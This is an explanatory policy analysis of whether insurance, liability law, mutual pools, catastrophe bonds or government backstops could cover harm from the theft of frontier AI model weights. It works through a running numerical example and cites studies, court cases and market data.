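On July 19, 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed computers around the world by sending out a faulty update. CrowdStrike had about 20% of its market, but its customers included half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and the effects spread to businesses that did not use its software, according to S&P Global. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated an average loss of $44 million per Fortune 500 company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Parametrix, which models cloud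 outages for insurers, expected cyber policies to pay no more than 10% to 20% of the losses, because large companies had high retentions and policy limits that were low for such a loss.

Insurers test themselves against far larger scenarios. In 2019 Lloyd's and several partners studied a hypothetical ransomware attack that spread by email to more than 600,000 businesses. In 2023 Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge modelled an attack on a major payments system, and measured lost economic output over five years rather than insurance claims.

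| Event or scenario | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | More than $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (Fortune 500 without Microsoft) | $5.4 billion | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion |
| Ransomware scenario, 2019 (worst version) | $193 billion | $27 billion |
| Payments scenario, 2023 | $3.5 trillion | – |

The two real events show that insurers protect themselves by leaving losses with policyholders. In the CrowdStrike outage, retentions and limits kept insurers' losses manageable, and the affected companies bore most of the total. The scenarios depend on their designers' assumptions about how far an attack spreads, and no event has yet approached their scale.

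### The nondiversification trap

If one insurer cannot cover a catastrophic loss, many insurers could each take a small share through reinsurance. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden explain in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* why insurers may not do this even when the industry has enough capital.

Their argument depends on heavy tails. Sharing ordinary risks always makes an insurer's results steadier. For losses with a tail index of α, the average of n independent losses is roughly n^(1/α − 1) times as spread out as a single loss (exactly so for a family of distributions called stable laws). With the index of 1.24 from the French police data, the average of ten losses is 0.64 times as spread out as one loss, so sharing helps, though less than usual. With the index of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues fitted to cyber catastrophes, the average is 2.2 times as spread out,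 so an insurer would be worse off swapping one such risk for a one-tenth share in each of ten.

An insurer cannot lose more than its capital, however, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs its owners nothing more. The benefit of sharing therefore falls at first and rises only once enough insurers take part and each share is small. If three insurers agree to share, each takes on two more disasters that could ruin it and gains little in return, whereas all of them may gain if a hundred agree. Nobody wants to be among the first three, so the market can get stuck with no cover. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could get the insurers to move together.

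Buyers' behavior can make correlated losses even harder to insure. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) shows that when buyers know their claims will arrive together, raising a low price can increase demand, and a market with no insurance can be stable. This makes sense if buyers doubt that an insurer charging low prices could pay everyone at once.

The trap describes attacks on ordinary companies better than it describes the labs' own policies. It assumes there are enough separate risks to share, and five labs with common suppliers do not provide them. A reinsurer could instead combine cyber catastrophes with hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unrelated to hacking, or pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Insurers' existing policy limits also cap extreme losses on each policy, which makes the trap less likely, but 10,000 policies could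 still pay out together.

### Are insurers worrying too much?

The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that insurers can absorb a loss that hits many policies at once. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put the insured loss worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. It thought this might be the largest single loss in the 20-year history of dedicated cyber insurance, but the loss was only 3% to 10% of the $15 billion in annual premiums. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) reports that the outage affected every airline in the Fortune 500 but far fewer of the software companies, which suggests that insurers can limit their exposure by choosing customers with different suppliers.

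In the running example, with five labs, the chance in any year of a theft that harms outsiders is about 2.5%. If cyber policies covered 10% to 20% of the $20 billion in harm, the share Parametrix estimated for the outage, insurers would pay $2 billion to $4 billion. That is well over a tenth of a year's premiums, but the expected cost is only $50 million to $100 million a year, less than 1% of premiums. Insurers could collect that much without customers noticing much. Keeping enough capital ready to pay the full amount in a single year would be harder, especially for an insurer that covers more than its share of the victims.

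The CrowdStrike outage, which the optimists cite, is an imperfect guide to an attack. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in little more than an hour and helped its customers recover, whereas an attacker would keep going and adapt to the response. The outage also happened two years before any model could break into a network like Zero Energy. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, argues that insurers have always relied on the delay between the discovery of a flaw and the damage it causes, and that AI is shortening that delay.

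Fears of a loss that would bankrupt the industry seem exaggerated, because policy limits are low and insurers left much of past losses with their customers. A loss several times larger than the CrowdStrike outage is much easier to imagine, and it would probably lead insurers to exclude more of the risk at the next renewal. Leung and colleagues say a serious failure at an AI provider would prove them wrong about concentration if it caused losses at many insured companies without much disruption to the insurance market.

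## How much of the harm to society would ever reach an insurer?

Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90% of the payments victims receive after ordinary accidents. After a model theft, the lab's insurer would pay for only a tiny share of the harm to others. In the running example, thefts cause outsiders an average of $100 million of harm a year (5% × 10% × $20 billion). If the policy excludes theft by states, the lab's insurer would pay about $50,000 of that on average. Nearly all of the $1.3 million pure premium goes towards the lab's own response costs.

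### What the victims would have to prove

Liability insurance pays only if the lab is liable. In the United States, that would usually require negligence, meaning that the lab failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND report by Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, explains that developers already owe a general duty of care. A court could expect them to secure their weights as one precaution. States may differ on when a developer is liable for someone else's misuse of its model.

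*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) applies the duty to theft, using the example of a lab that guards its weights poorly against its own staff, one of whom steals the model and uses it to kill many people. Product liability, which can make a seller pay for a defective product, would not help the victims because the lab never sold or distributed the stolen copy, but negligence law would still apply. A federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot counts as a product, but that makes little difference to victims of a theft.

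The thief's crime does not automatically excuse the lab. Many American courts do not accept someone else's crime as a defence if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The closest precedent is a lawsuit against the federal government by the widow of Robert Stevens, who died in 2001 after someone sent anthrax through the post. She alleged that the anthrax came from a poorly secured army laboratory. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory with such material has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011, before any court had decided whether the laboratory was careless.

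Other courts are warier. North Carolina's Supreme Court said in 2013 that possessing a legal but dangerous object does not automatically make its owner liable when someone takes it and commits a crime. Ramakrishnan thinks courts often do recognise a duty when the stolen thing is dangerous and the harm is severe and easy to foresee. The weights of a model known to be good at hacking would probably meet those conditions, but those of a weaker model might not.

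The victims would next have to show that the lab's security fell short of reasonable care. New state laws may help them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The act sets no minimum level of security, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a victim's lawyer could compare what the lab promised with what it did. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to disclose their precautions against misuse.

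Negligence law requires reasonable care, which may not be enough to stop an intelligence service. If a lab did everything its peers did and a state still broke in, a jury could well find that the lab was not negligent. States commit four-fifths of the thefts in the running example, so this defence could matter a great deal.

### Did this theft, and this model, make the difference?

Causation is probably the hardest part of the case, because the victims must prove two links. The first is that better security would have kept this thief out. If the lab skipped a background check that the spy would have passed, skipping it did not cause the theft. The second is that the attacker used this model and could not have done the same damage without it. Because open models are only months behind in hacking ability, the lab could argue that the attacker would have done the same damage with a free one.

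Evidence on the second link may not exist. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer can log how people use a model through its own service, but not how they use a downloaded copy. The developer can't log how a stolen copy is used either. The victims of a cyberattack might know only that the intruder was unusually fast.

Courts sometimes relax the standard of proof when the usual standard would defeat a whole class of deserving claims, as they did for people with asbestos-related cancers. They are also more lenient on causation when the defendant was plainly careless. In one case that Ramakrishnan cites, nobody noticed that a sailor was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen, and the ship's captain did not search for him. An appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages, though nobody could show that a search would have saved the man. Courts might be similarly lenient on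 causation in claims against a lab that left its weights on a badly protected server.

Some harm falls outside negligence law even when its cause is clear. The general duty of care protects people and property, but Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that duties concerning other kinds of injury are more limited. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover income they lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The same rule could bar claims from shops that lost trade because a stolen model had shut down the local bank. Courts most readily award damages for injury and physical destruction, but a lab's cyber insurance tends to exclude both.

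The running example assumes a 30% chance of liability. Victims would have about the same chance if they had to win on four independent questions (care, the thief's crime, causation and the kind of damage) with a three-in-four chance on each (0.75⁴ is about 32%). The questions are not really independent, since strong evidence of carelessness would also improve the odds on causation. No known ruling has applied any of these rules to stolen weights. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, has a project on AI liability under way, with Ramakrishnan as one of its reporters, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

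Some scholars want victims to be compensated without having to prove that the AI developer was careless. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, where the law makes the blaster pay for damage however careful he was. Ramakrishnan objects that this "strict liability" would discourage the release of models that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan also doubts that current doctrine allows it, because courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are dangerous in themselves rather than through misuse.

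The choice of liability rule matters little to insurers. Under strict liability, the lab would be liable every time a theft harmed outsiders, and its expected liability would rise from $30 million a year to $100 million. The pure premium for a policy excluding state theft would rise only from $1.30 million to $1.43 million, because the policy limit would leave most of the increase uninsured.

### Limits, capacity and harm

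Small businesses commonly buy around $1 million of cyber cover. The largest companies combine policies from many insurers to reach several hundred million dollars, and even that can fall well short of their losses. Equifax, the credit-reporting company whose 2017 breach exposed data on about 147 million people, had $125 million of cyber insurance and spent well over $1 billion on the breach.

The table compares limits like these with other sums. The figures for the largest policies, the most coverage one company could buy, and insurers' capital come from Trout. Those for the 11 September attacks and COVID-19 come from Trout and colleagues and are in 2026 dollars.

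| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cover, at the highest reported figure | $300 million |
| Largest single property or liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators | Low billions |
| One year's cyber premiums worldwide | About $15 billion |
| Most cover that any one company could buy | $20 billion |
| Harm to outsiders in the running example | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's funds on hand | $131 billion |
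| 11 September attacks, including lost output | $150 billion |
| Capital of American property and liability insurers | $1.1 trillion |
| Health losses from COVID-19 in the United States | More than $10 trillion |

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues estimated that catastrophes in the "low tens of billions" of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They consider much larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, all but uninsurable without government help. This threshold is rough, but it fits what happened after the 11 September attacks, when insurers paid $32.5 billion and many then stopped covering terrorism.

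The $1.1 trillion of capital also has to back every American policy on homes, cars, factories and hospitals. Trout puts the total cover on those policies at very roughly $30 trillion to $45 trillion, so no group of insurers would stake much of the capital on a few AI labs.

The running example's $20 billion disaster is therefore about as large as the private market could bear, and nearly 70 times the lab's policy limit. Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 insurers could offer cover in the billions to companies that use AI agents, if the insurers cooperate on data, standards and testing. A $2 billion limit would still leave nine-tenths of the harm in the example uncovered.

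Much of the harm from a larger disaster would never become a claim against anyone. Of the $150 billion attributed to the 11 September attacks, deaths account for $14 billion and property for $42 billion. Most of the rest was lost output, which Trout and colleagues link largely to frightened consumers. A restaurant that loses customers because people are afraid to go out has nobody to sue, and its own insurance probably does not cover the loss.

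### Who bears the $100 million?

In the running example, courts leave victims to bear 70% of the expected harm, or $70 million a year, and the lab owes the other $30 million. After a theft by criminals, the insurer first pays the lab's response costs, which leaves $175 million of the policy limit for victims. The chance of a theft by criminals that harms outsiders and makes the lab liable is 1% × 10% × 30%, or 0.03% a year, so the insurer's expected payment to victims is $52,500 a year. If the policy also covered theft by states, the expected payment would be $262,500 a year.

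Whether victims receive the rest of the $30 million depends on how much money the lab has left. The table compares a lab that could pay $2 billion after the theft with one that could pay the whole $20 billion. The policy again excludes state theft.

| Who bears the expected harm, per year | Lab with $2 billion left | Lab that can pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's insurer | $0.05 million | $0.05 million |
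| Lab | $3.0 million | $29.9 million |
| Victims and their own insurers | $96.9 million | $70.0 million |

The lab's wealth and the victims' own insurance both matter far more to victims than the lab's insurance does. If the victims' cyber policies paid 10% to 20% of the losses, the share that Parametrix estimated for the CrowdStrike outage, their insurers would pay an average of $10 million to $20 million a year, at least 190 times what the lab's insurer would pay. Most of the insured losses would therefore fall on insurers that had never examined the lab's security or received a premium from it.

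Those insurers could try to recover their money, since an insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. A group of large insurers could afford investigators and expert witnesses that a small business could not, so the lab might be more likely to be held liable than it first appears. Even if the insurers won, they could collect no more than the lab and its insurer were able to pay.

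### When a lab cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account of defendants who cannot pay for the harm they cause. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because that is all anyone can take from him. Suppose he can spend x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best x for society minimises x + p(x) × harm. If he cares only about his average wealth, he will minimise x + p(x) × assets, so he spends too little when his assets are smaller than the harm.

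He also has less reason to buy insurance. If he bought the full $100,000 of cover at a fair price, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Similarly, a lab that could pay only $2 billion would gain nothing from nine-tenths of what it spent on a $20 billion policy. Low limits may therefore reflect weak demand as well as insurers' caution.

Shavell found the problem milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a defendant who takes proper care is not liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan relies on this point to argue for negligence. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm, and the chance of that harm is 2% without a safety programme. The table shows the costs of his three options.

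| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of harm | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Cost plus expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.40 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, though the comprehensive one is by far the best for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to do more. This is true for the advanced programme if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because the developer could then pay $50 million and owe no damages, which is better than the $60 million alternative.

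If the court instead required the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would save money by being negligent. On these numbers, it would need about $30 billion in assets before the programme cost it less than negligence. Negligence law thus gives a rich lab a reason to take proper care even when the possible harm is several times its wealth, but it gives a poor lab less reason to do so.

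### At what size of loss do the labs run out of money?

In a 2025 study, Trout asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, the most he thought one company could insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could clearly pay. Many startups plausibly could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. He concluded, to his surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem.

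His figures for the startups are out of date. In 2025 he valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and thought a $20 billion liability might well bankrupt it. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand and could pay that amount, unless its large commitments to buy computing power had first claim on the money.

A year before that study, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) described an "extreme judgment-proof problem" in which few if any parties could pay for an AI catastrophe. The two views are compatible because they concern different sizes of loss.

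| Liability | Who could probably pay |
|---|---|
| $300 million | All the leading labs |
| $20 billion | The four technology giants and, by 2026, Anthropic |
| $150 billion | Some or all of the giants, with difficulty |
| $1 trillion | Nobody, from net assets |
| $10 trillion | Nobody |

The giants' trillions of dollars in stock market value would not help much in the bottom rows, because a company facing a trillion-dollar judgment could not sell new shares at the old price. The 2025 finding is the better guide for a theft with consequences like the running example's, but the 2024 warning would apply to every lab if a stolen model helped someone start a pandemic.

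Trout plays down the problem mainly because a company's leaders care about more than its current assets. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition, future profits and overconfidence matter more. He may be right about these founders. But his argument also weakens the case for relying on liability at all, since a lab that would act much the same with $20 billion in reserve might not respond much to a lawsuit it could afford.

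### Would a small policy make a lab careless?

According to Trout, the moral hazard from insurance depends mainly on the policy limit. With a $300 million limit, it would be slight. If a security measure cut the yearly chance of theft in the running example from 5% to 4%, an uninsured lab that could pay any judgment would save an average of $27.5 million a year: $21.5 million in response costs and lost model value, and $6 million in liability. If the lab had a policy that covered theft by states, and the insurer didn't lower the premium to match, about $1.3 million of that saving would go to the insurer and the lab would keep about 95% of its financial incentive to adopt the measure.

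A larger gap exists with or without insurance. The same measure would spare outsiders $20 million of harm a year, but the lab would count only the $6 million for which it expected to be liable. If the measure cost $30 million, the lab would reject it, even though it would prevent $41.5 million of losses in all. The benefit to society is somewhat smaller than that total, because part of the model's lost value may be a rival's gain. A lab with only $2 billion left to pay victims would count $0.6 million of the harm to outsiders.

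The lab's strongest reason to protect its weights is therefore the model's commercial value, which standard policies don't cover. That reason weakens as the model ages. A two-year-old model might have little commercial value left and still be dangerous if a malicious actor stole it.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability may even discourage companies from investigating risks, because what they find can become evidence against them. A lab would probably never be sued over an old theft if it didn't look for one, and searching its systems for signs of the theft might give future victims the proof they need. A policy that paid for investigations would cover part of the expense but wouldn't remove this risk.

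A small policy gives the insurer little reason to correct any of this. The insurer would spend at most $1.3 million a year to get the lab to adopt the measure, and that might pay for one serious break-in attempt by hired specialists. With a $20 billion limit, the measure would save the insurer about $7.2 million a year, enough to pay for closer supervision. But the lab would then keep only about three-quarters of its own incentive to adopt the measure, unless the insurer could see the improvement and lower the premium in return.

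The case for higher limits depends on whether insurers can see how careful a lab is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that requiring companies to insure tends to make them more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful if insurers can't. If an insurer knew a lab only through a questionnaire, a $20 billion policy could leave victims much better compensated, but the thefts that harmed them might become a little more common.

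## Could a pool, a catastrophe bond or a government guarantee fill the gap?

A government guarantee could cover most of the harm from a stolen model, even when the thief is a foreign state, but taxpayers would lose money if the government charged too little for it. A pool of labs or a catastrophe bond might add a few billion dollars of coverage, but victims would still bear most of a $20 billion loss. None of the three would detect a theft that the lab had missed.

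| Obstacle | Pool of labs | Catastrophe bond | Government guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Eases, if members share records of attacks | Remains, and investors charge extra for it | Remains, but a wrong price would not bankrupt the state |
| State attackers | Remain, unless the law forbids the exclusion | Remain, if the bond follows policies that exclude them | Disappear as an obstacle, if the law says so |
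| Correlation | Gets worse, with few members and shared suppliers | Eases for insurers, but investors fear a market crash | Mostly disappears, because the state can borrow |
| Losses beyond capacity | Remain above a few billion dollars | Remain above a few hundred million dollars at first | Disappear, except for the very largest |

### A compulsory policy for a few labs

In his 2025 study, Trout proposes a law requiring the few frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance for named catastrophes, with a limit of about $2 billion or more. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating and could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. He contrasts this with a weaker law that would make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Under that law, insurers would compete to sell policies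 and would exclude catastrophes wherever they legally could.

After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few specialists might sell a lab a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. He thinks the market would probably fail much above $500 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. In the running example, its expected payout for harm from theft is only $3 million a year (0.15% × $2 billion), though the policy would also cover catastrophes unrelated to theft.

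The law would therefore have to create a new insurer. Trout's first choice is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, like the one American nuclear operators formed. If the labs could not agree on one, the government would force insurers into a joint underwriting association, where they share a risk that none of them wants. He expects the mutual to spend more on preventing losses and to be cheaper, since it would return any surplus to the labs.

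A pure captive, which insures only its parent company, would not satisfy the law. If it did, Google and Microsoft could comply by putting their own money into a subsidiary, and no outsider would examine their security. Smaller labs would have to find cover without those two companies in the pool. The parent also controls its captive, so the captive would not restrain a founder who is overconfident or racing to release a model before a rival.

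The evidence that a specialised insurer would make labs safer comes from other industries. According to Trout, nearly all the prominent cases of insurers acting as effective regulators involve mutuals, whose members share losses and so have reason to watch each other. The main exception he describes is American Nuclear Insurers, which has shareholders. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium to the results. An AI mutual could borrow engineers from the labs to do similar work. Members could also pool records of attempted break-ins, which would give an insurer much more to learn from, since no thefts have been confirmed.

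Theft would be harder for a mutual to handle than reactor safety, because better defences at one lab may send thieves to another. Trout says cyber insurers have struggled with this problem. Each lab would also have to show its defences to a body that its competitors own, and an intelligence service that broke into the mutual could find every lab's weak points in one place.

Negligence law creates another problem, because courts often judge a company's care by what its industry normally does. If one insurer covers every lab, research that raises this standard makes its lagging clients easier to sue. Trout thinks this insurer would help the weakest labs reach the standard but would have less interest in raising it. This is one reason he prefers strict liability.

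A mutual would also bring in little new money. If five labs each paid $100 million a year, the mutual would need four years to save enough for one $2 billion claim. To cover a claim that size sooner, it would have to buy reinsurance or demand more from its members. If a state used the same software flaw to steal from two labs, claims could double while every member was paying to investigate its own systems.

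Victims would still be better off. With a $2 billion limit and no exclusion for states, the expected payment to them is $3 million per lab a year, or 3% of the expected harm, compared with $52,500 under the running example's policy, which doesn't cover state theft. Trout's examples of forbidden exclusions don't mention attacks by states, so the law would have to forbid excluding those too. If it allowed that exclusion and the insurer could always prove that it applied, the expected payment would fall from $3 million to $0.6 million.

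### What the shipowners did

Shipowners had a similar problem in the 1850s, when a new British law exposed them to claims for injured crew and passengers and for damage to other people's property. Insurers did not want the risk, so the owners formed clubs to insure each other. Today 12 clubs cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance that reaches $3.1 billion per claim. Agreements among the clubs raise the limit to about $9 billion.

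*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes pools on this model for AI agents in finance, health care and human resources. One pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would pay the rest. Large suppliers and users of AI would have to join, because otherwise the members would mostly be companies with poor safeguards. The pools would pay victims without requiring proof of fault, then recover money from any member whose negligence caused the harm.

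Afroze is writing about malfunctioning agents, but a pool that paid without proof of fault would also help victims of a model theft, who would no longer have to show that the lab's security was careless. They would still need evidence that the attacker used the stolen model. Including the companies that use AI would raise more money than five labs could. But a hospital, for example, cannot improve a lab's security, so its contributions would subsidise the lab. The shipping clubs also have advantages that no AI pool could copy. They spread losses over most of the world's fleet, and their members almost always know when they have lost a ship, while a lab might not notice that its model has been stolen.

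### How a catastrophe bond works

Catastrophe bonds pass a risk to investors such as hedge funds and pension funds. The company that wants cover, called the sponsor, sets up a separate legal entity, which sells bonds and holds the proceeds in safe assets. Investors receive a yearly payment from the sponsor on top of the income from those assets. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the entity gives some or all of the money to the sponsor. Otherwise, the investors get their money back. Because the money is already set aside, the sponsor doesn't have to worry about whether its insurer can pay.

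A bond's trigger is the condition that releases the money. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a Geneva Association report, describes three kinds in cyber bonds. An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's own losses, and an industry-loss trigger depends on an estimate of losses across all insurers. A parametric trigger depends on a measurement, such as how long parts of a large American cloud service are down, which is the measure used in Hannover Re's $13.75 million bond of 2024.

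Beazley sold the first cyber catastrophe bond privately in 2023 and raised $81.5 million in three stages. The table lists the later bonds that large investors can resell.

| Sponsor | Sold | Size | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS | November 2023 | $75 million | Sponsor's losses from one event |
| Chubb | December 2023 | $150 million | Sponsor's losses from one event |
| Beazley | December 2023 | $140 million | Sponsor's losses from one event |
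| Swiss Re | December 2023 | $50 million | Industry losses from one event |
| Beazley | May 2024 | $160 million | Sponsor's losses from one event |
| Beazley | September 2024 | $210 million | Sponsor's losses from one event |
| Beazley | December 2025 | $300 million | Sponsor's losses from one event |
| Chubb | By the end of 2025 | $150 million | Sponsor's losses from several events combined |

These add up to $1.235 billion, but the four from 2023 had two-year terms. No new bonds came to market in the first eight months of 2026 (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). In July the rating agency S&P said the market was small because ordinary reinsurance was plentiful (Willard, 2026, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*). Beazley returned to the market in November, seeking at least $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns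 with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

Investors charge a lot to cover cyber catastrophes. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* gives the terms of Beazley's $300 million bond, which has three layers. The lowest begins to pay Beazley when one event costs it $500 million. Investors in that layer expect to lose 2.05% of their money a year and receive 10.5%, or 5.1 times the expected loss. Investors in the highest layer, which begins at $1 billion, receive 8.5 times the expected loss. Bonds on hurricanes and other property risks paid an average of 2.97 times the expected loss in 2025, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

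None of these bonds insures an AI lab, but a thief who used a stolen model to attack thousands of companies could still trigger them, because payouts depend on insurers' claims, whatever tools the attacker used. However, conventional cyber policies exclude many state-backed attacks, and losses that Beazley's policies exclude cannot count towards its bond. Most of the bonds also cover losses from only one event at a time. If criminals used the model in hundreds of break-ins over eight months, each might count as a separate event and be too small to trigger a payout. Chubb's newest bond would suit that case better because it adds up losses across events.

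### A bond for AI catastrophes

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. Each developer would pay a basic rate plus a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a developer's licence.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and demand a margin of four to six times that. The yearly rate would be:

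2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five labs each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The 2% is a guess, but it is not far from the running example, where five labs face a 2.5% yearly chance of a theft that harms outsiders. The amount of cover is a bigger weakness, because the bond would at first pay at most one-fortieth of the $20 billion in harm, and the labs would have to share that payout.

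### Can any trigger work for a secret theft?

Suppose the labs sell a three-year bond in January 2027. That June a foreign state copies one lab's model, and nobody notices. In spring 2030 the state uses the copy to shut down hospitals across the United States. Investigators then discover the theft, the hospitals sue, and in 2034 a court holds the lab liable.

| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confirmed theft of weights | The 2027 bond pays nothing, because nobody confirms the theft in time |
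| Court ruling against the lab | Investors in the 2027 bond got their money back four years before the ruling |
| Industry losses caused by AI | A bond in force in 2030 pays, if someone can show that AI caused the losses |
| All insured cyber losses | A bond in force in 2030 pays, if the losses are large enough and policies cover them |

A trigger based on confirmed theft has problems even when the lab notices in time. The lab would receive the money and control the best evidence, so investors would want their own investigators inside its systems. The bond could also pay out after a theft that harmed no outsiders.

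Reti and Weil accept that waiting for courts would leave victims unpaid and investors uncertain for years. They suggest combining the two triggers, so that the money goes into escrow after a measurable technical failure and is released after a court ruling. That would help if the lab discovered the theft before the bond matured, but in the example above the lab doesn't discover it in time. Keeping $500 million locked up until 2034 in case an old theft was discovered would cost the labs another $200 million to $280 million at the proposed rates.

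A better design would pay for harm that occurs during the bond's term, whenever the theft happened. The delay would then matter much less, but investors who bought in 2030 would take on the risk from undetected thefts in earlier years, as a lab's new insurer does. They would also need a reliable measure of the harm. Pain found that indices of cyber losses were still too new to have a good record.

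The last trigger in the table is the most practical because nobody has to prove that the attacker used AI, let alone a stolen model. It also gives labs the least reason to be careful, because they would pay for cover against cyberattacks in general, and a lab with poor security would share the cost of its mistakes with the others.

### Would investors want this risk?

Investors like hurricane bonds largely because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI catastrophe might make technology shares crash, so a pension fund could lose money on its catastrophe bonds and its shares in the same week. In a 2020 survey that Pain cites, only 5% of investors in insurance-linked securities found cyber risk attractive, partly for this reason.

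Reti and Weil reply that investors could hold the bonds and also bet against technology shares. A hedge fund could do this, but the bet would cost money in every year without a disaster and would only pass the market loss to whoever took the other side. Past cyberattacks are somewhat reassuring, since Pain reports an analysis in which the broker Guy Carpenter found that large incidents such as NotPetya had little lasting effect on American share prices. But none of those incidents gave investors reason to doubt the whole AI industry.

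Correlation would probably make a small AI bond expensive but not impossible to sell. A $20 billion bond would be much harder to sell. One person Pain interviewed in 2024 thought sponsors might sell $2 billion to $3 billion of cyber bonds and similar securities within three years. In the next two years, they added $450 million of resaleable bonds, plus whatever Beazley raised in its latest sale. The hurricane bond market also started slowly, and grew quickly only after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 drove up the price of ordinary reinsurance. A market for AI bonds might likewise grow fastest after a catastrophic loss, too late to help cover it.

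### What the terrorism programme leaves out

The US government already shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. Once the industry's losses from an attack pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. It charges no premium in advance but can recover money afterwards through surcharges on policyholders. Since 2016 the Treasury has treated most standalone cyber policies as eligible for this support.

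The programme would provide almost no help after a model theft. The Treasury secretary must first certify an attack as terrorism, which requires a violent or dangerous act meant to coerce the American public or influence the government. A spy who copies a file is trying to do neither, and most criminals only want money. The secretary also cannot certify an act that is part of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation claims. Even if the theft in the running example were certified, the insurer's $125 million payment for response costs would fall below the $200 million threshold.

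A later attack could qualify, for example if a hostile group used the stolen model to black out a city and issued demands to the government. But the programme shares only losses that insurers owe. Snape (2026) warns in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America’s terrorism backstop* that policy exclusions can leave businesses exposed despite the programme. Both chambers of Congress have passed seven-year extensions with different thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but thought cyberattacks still needed to be addressed, according to *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business* (Recamara, 2026).

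Officials have spent more than four years studying a separate backstop for cyber catastrophes. Congress's auditor, GAO, called for the study in June 2022, after finding estimates for a single severe incident ranging from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion, according to Leader's Edge. In the first phase, which ended in December 2023, officials examined whether a federal response was justified, according to the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office (2024). By then they had reached a "tentative conclusion" that any backstop should concentrate on catastrophes, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023). In 2024 they began the second phase, on what form the backstop should take. In April 2026 the Department of Homeland Security still described the joint assessment as future work.

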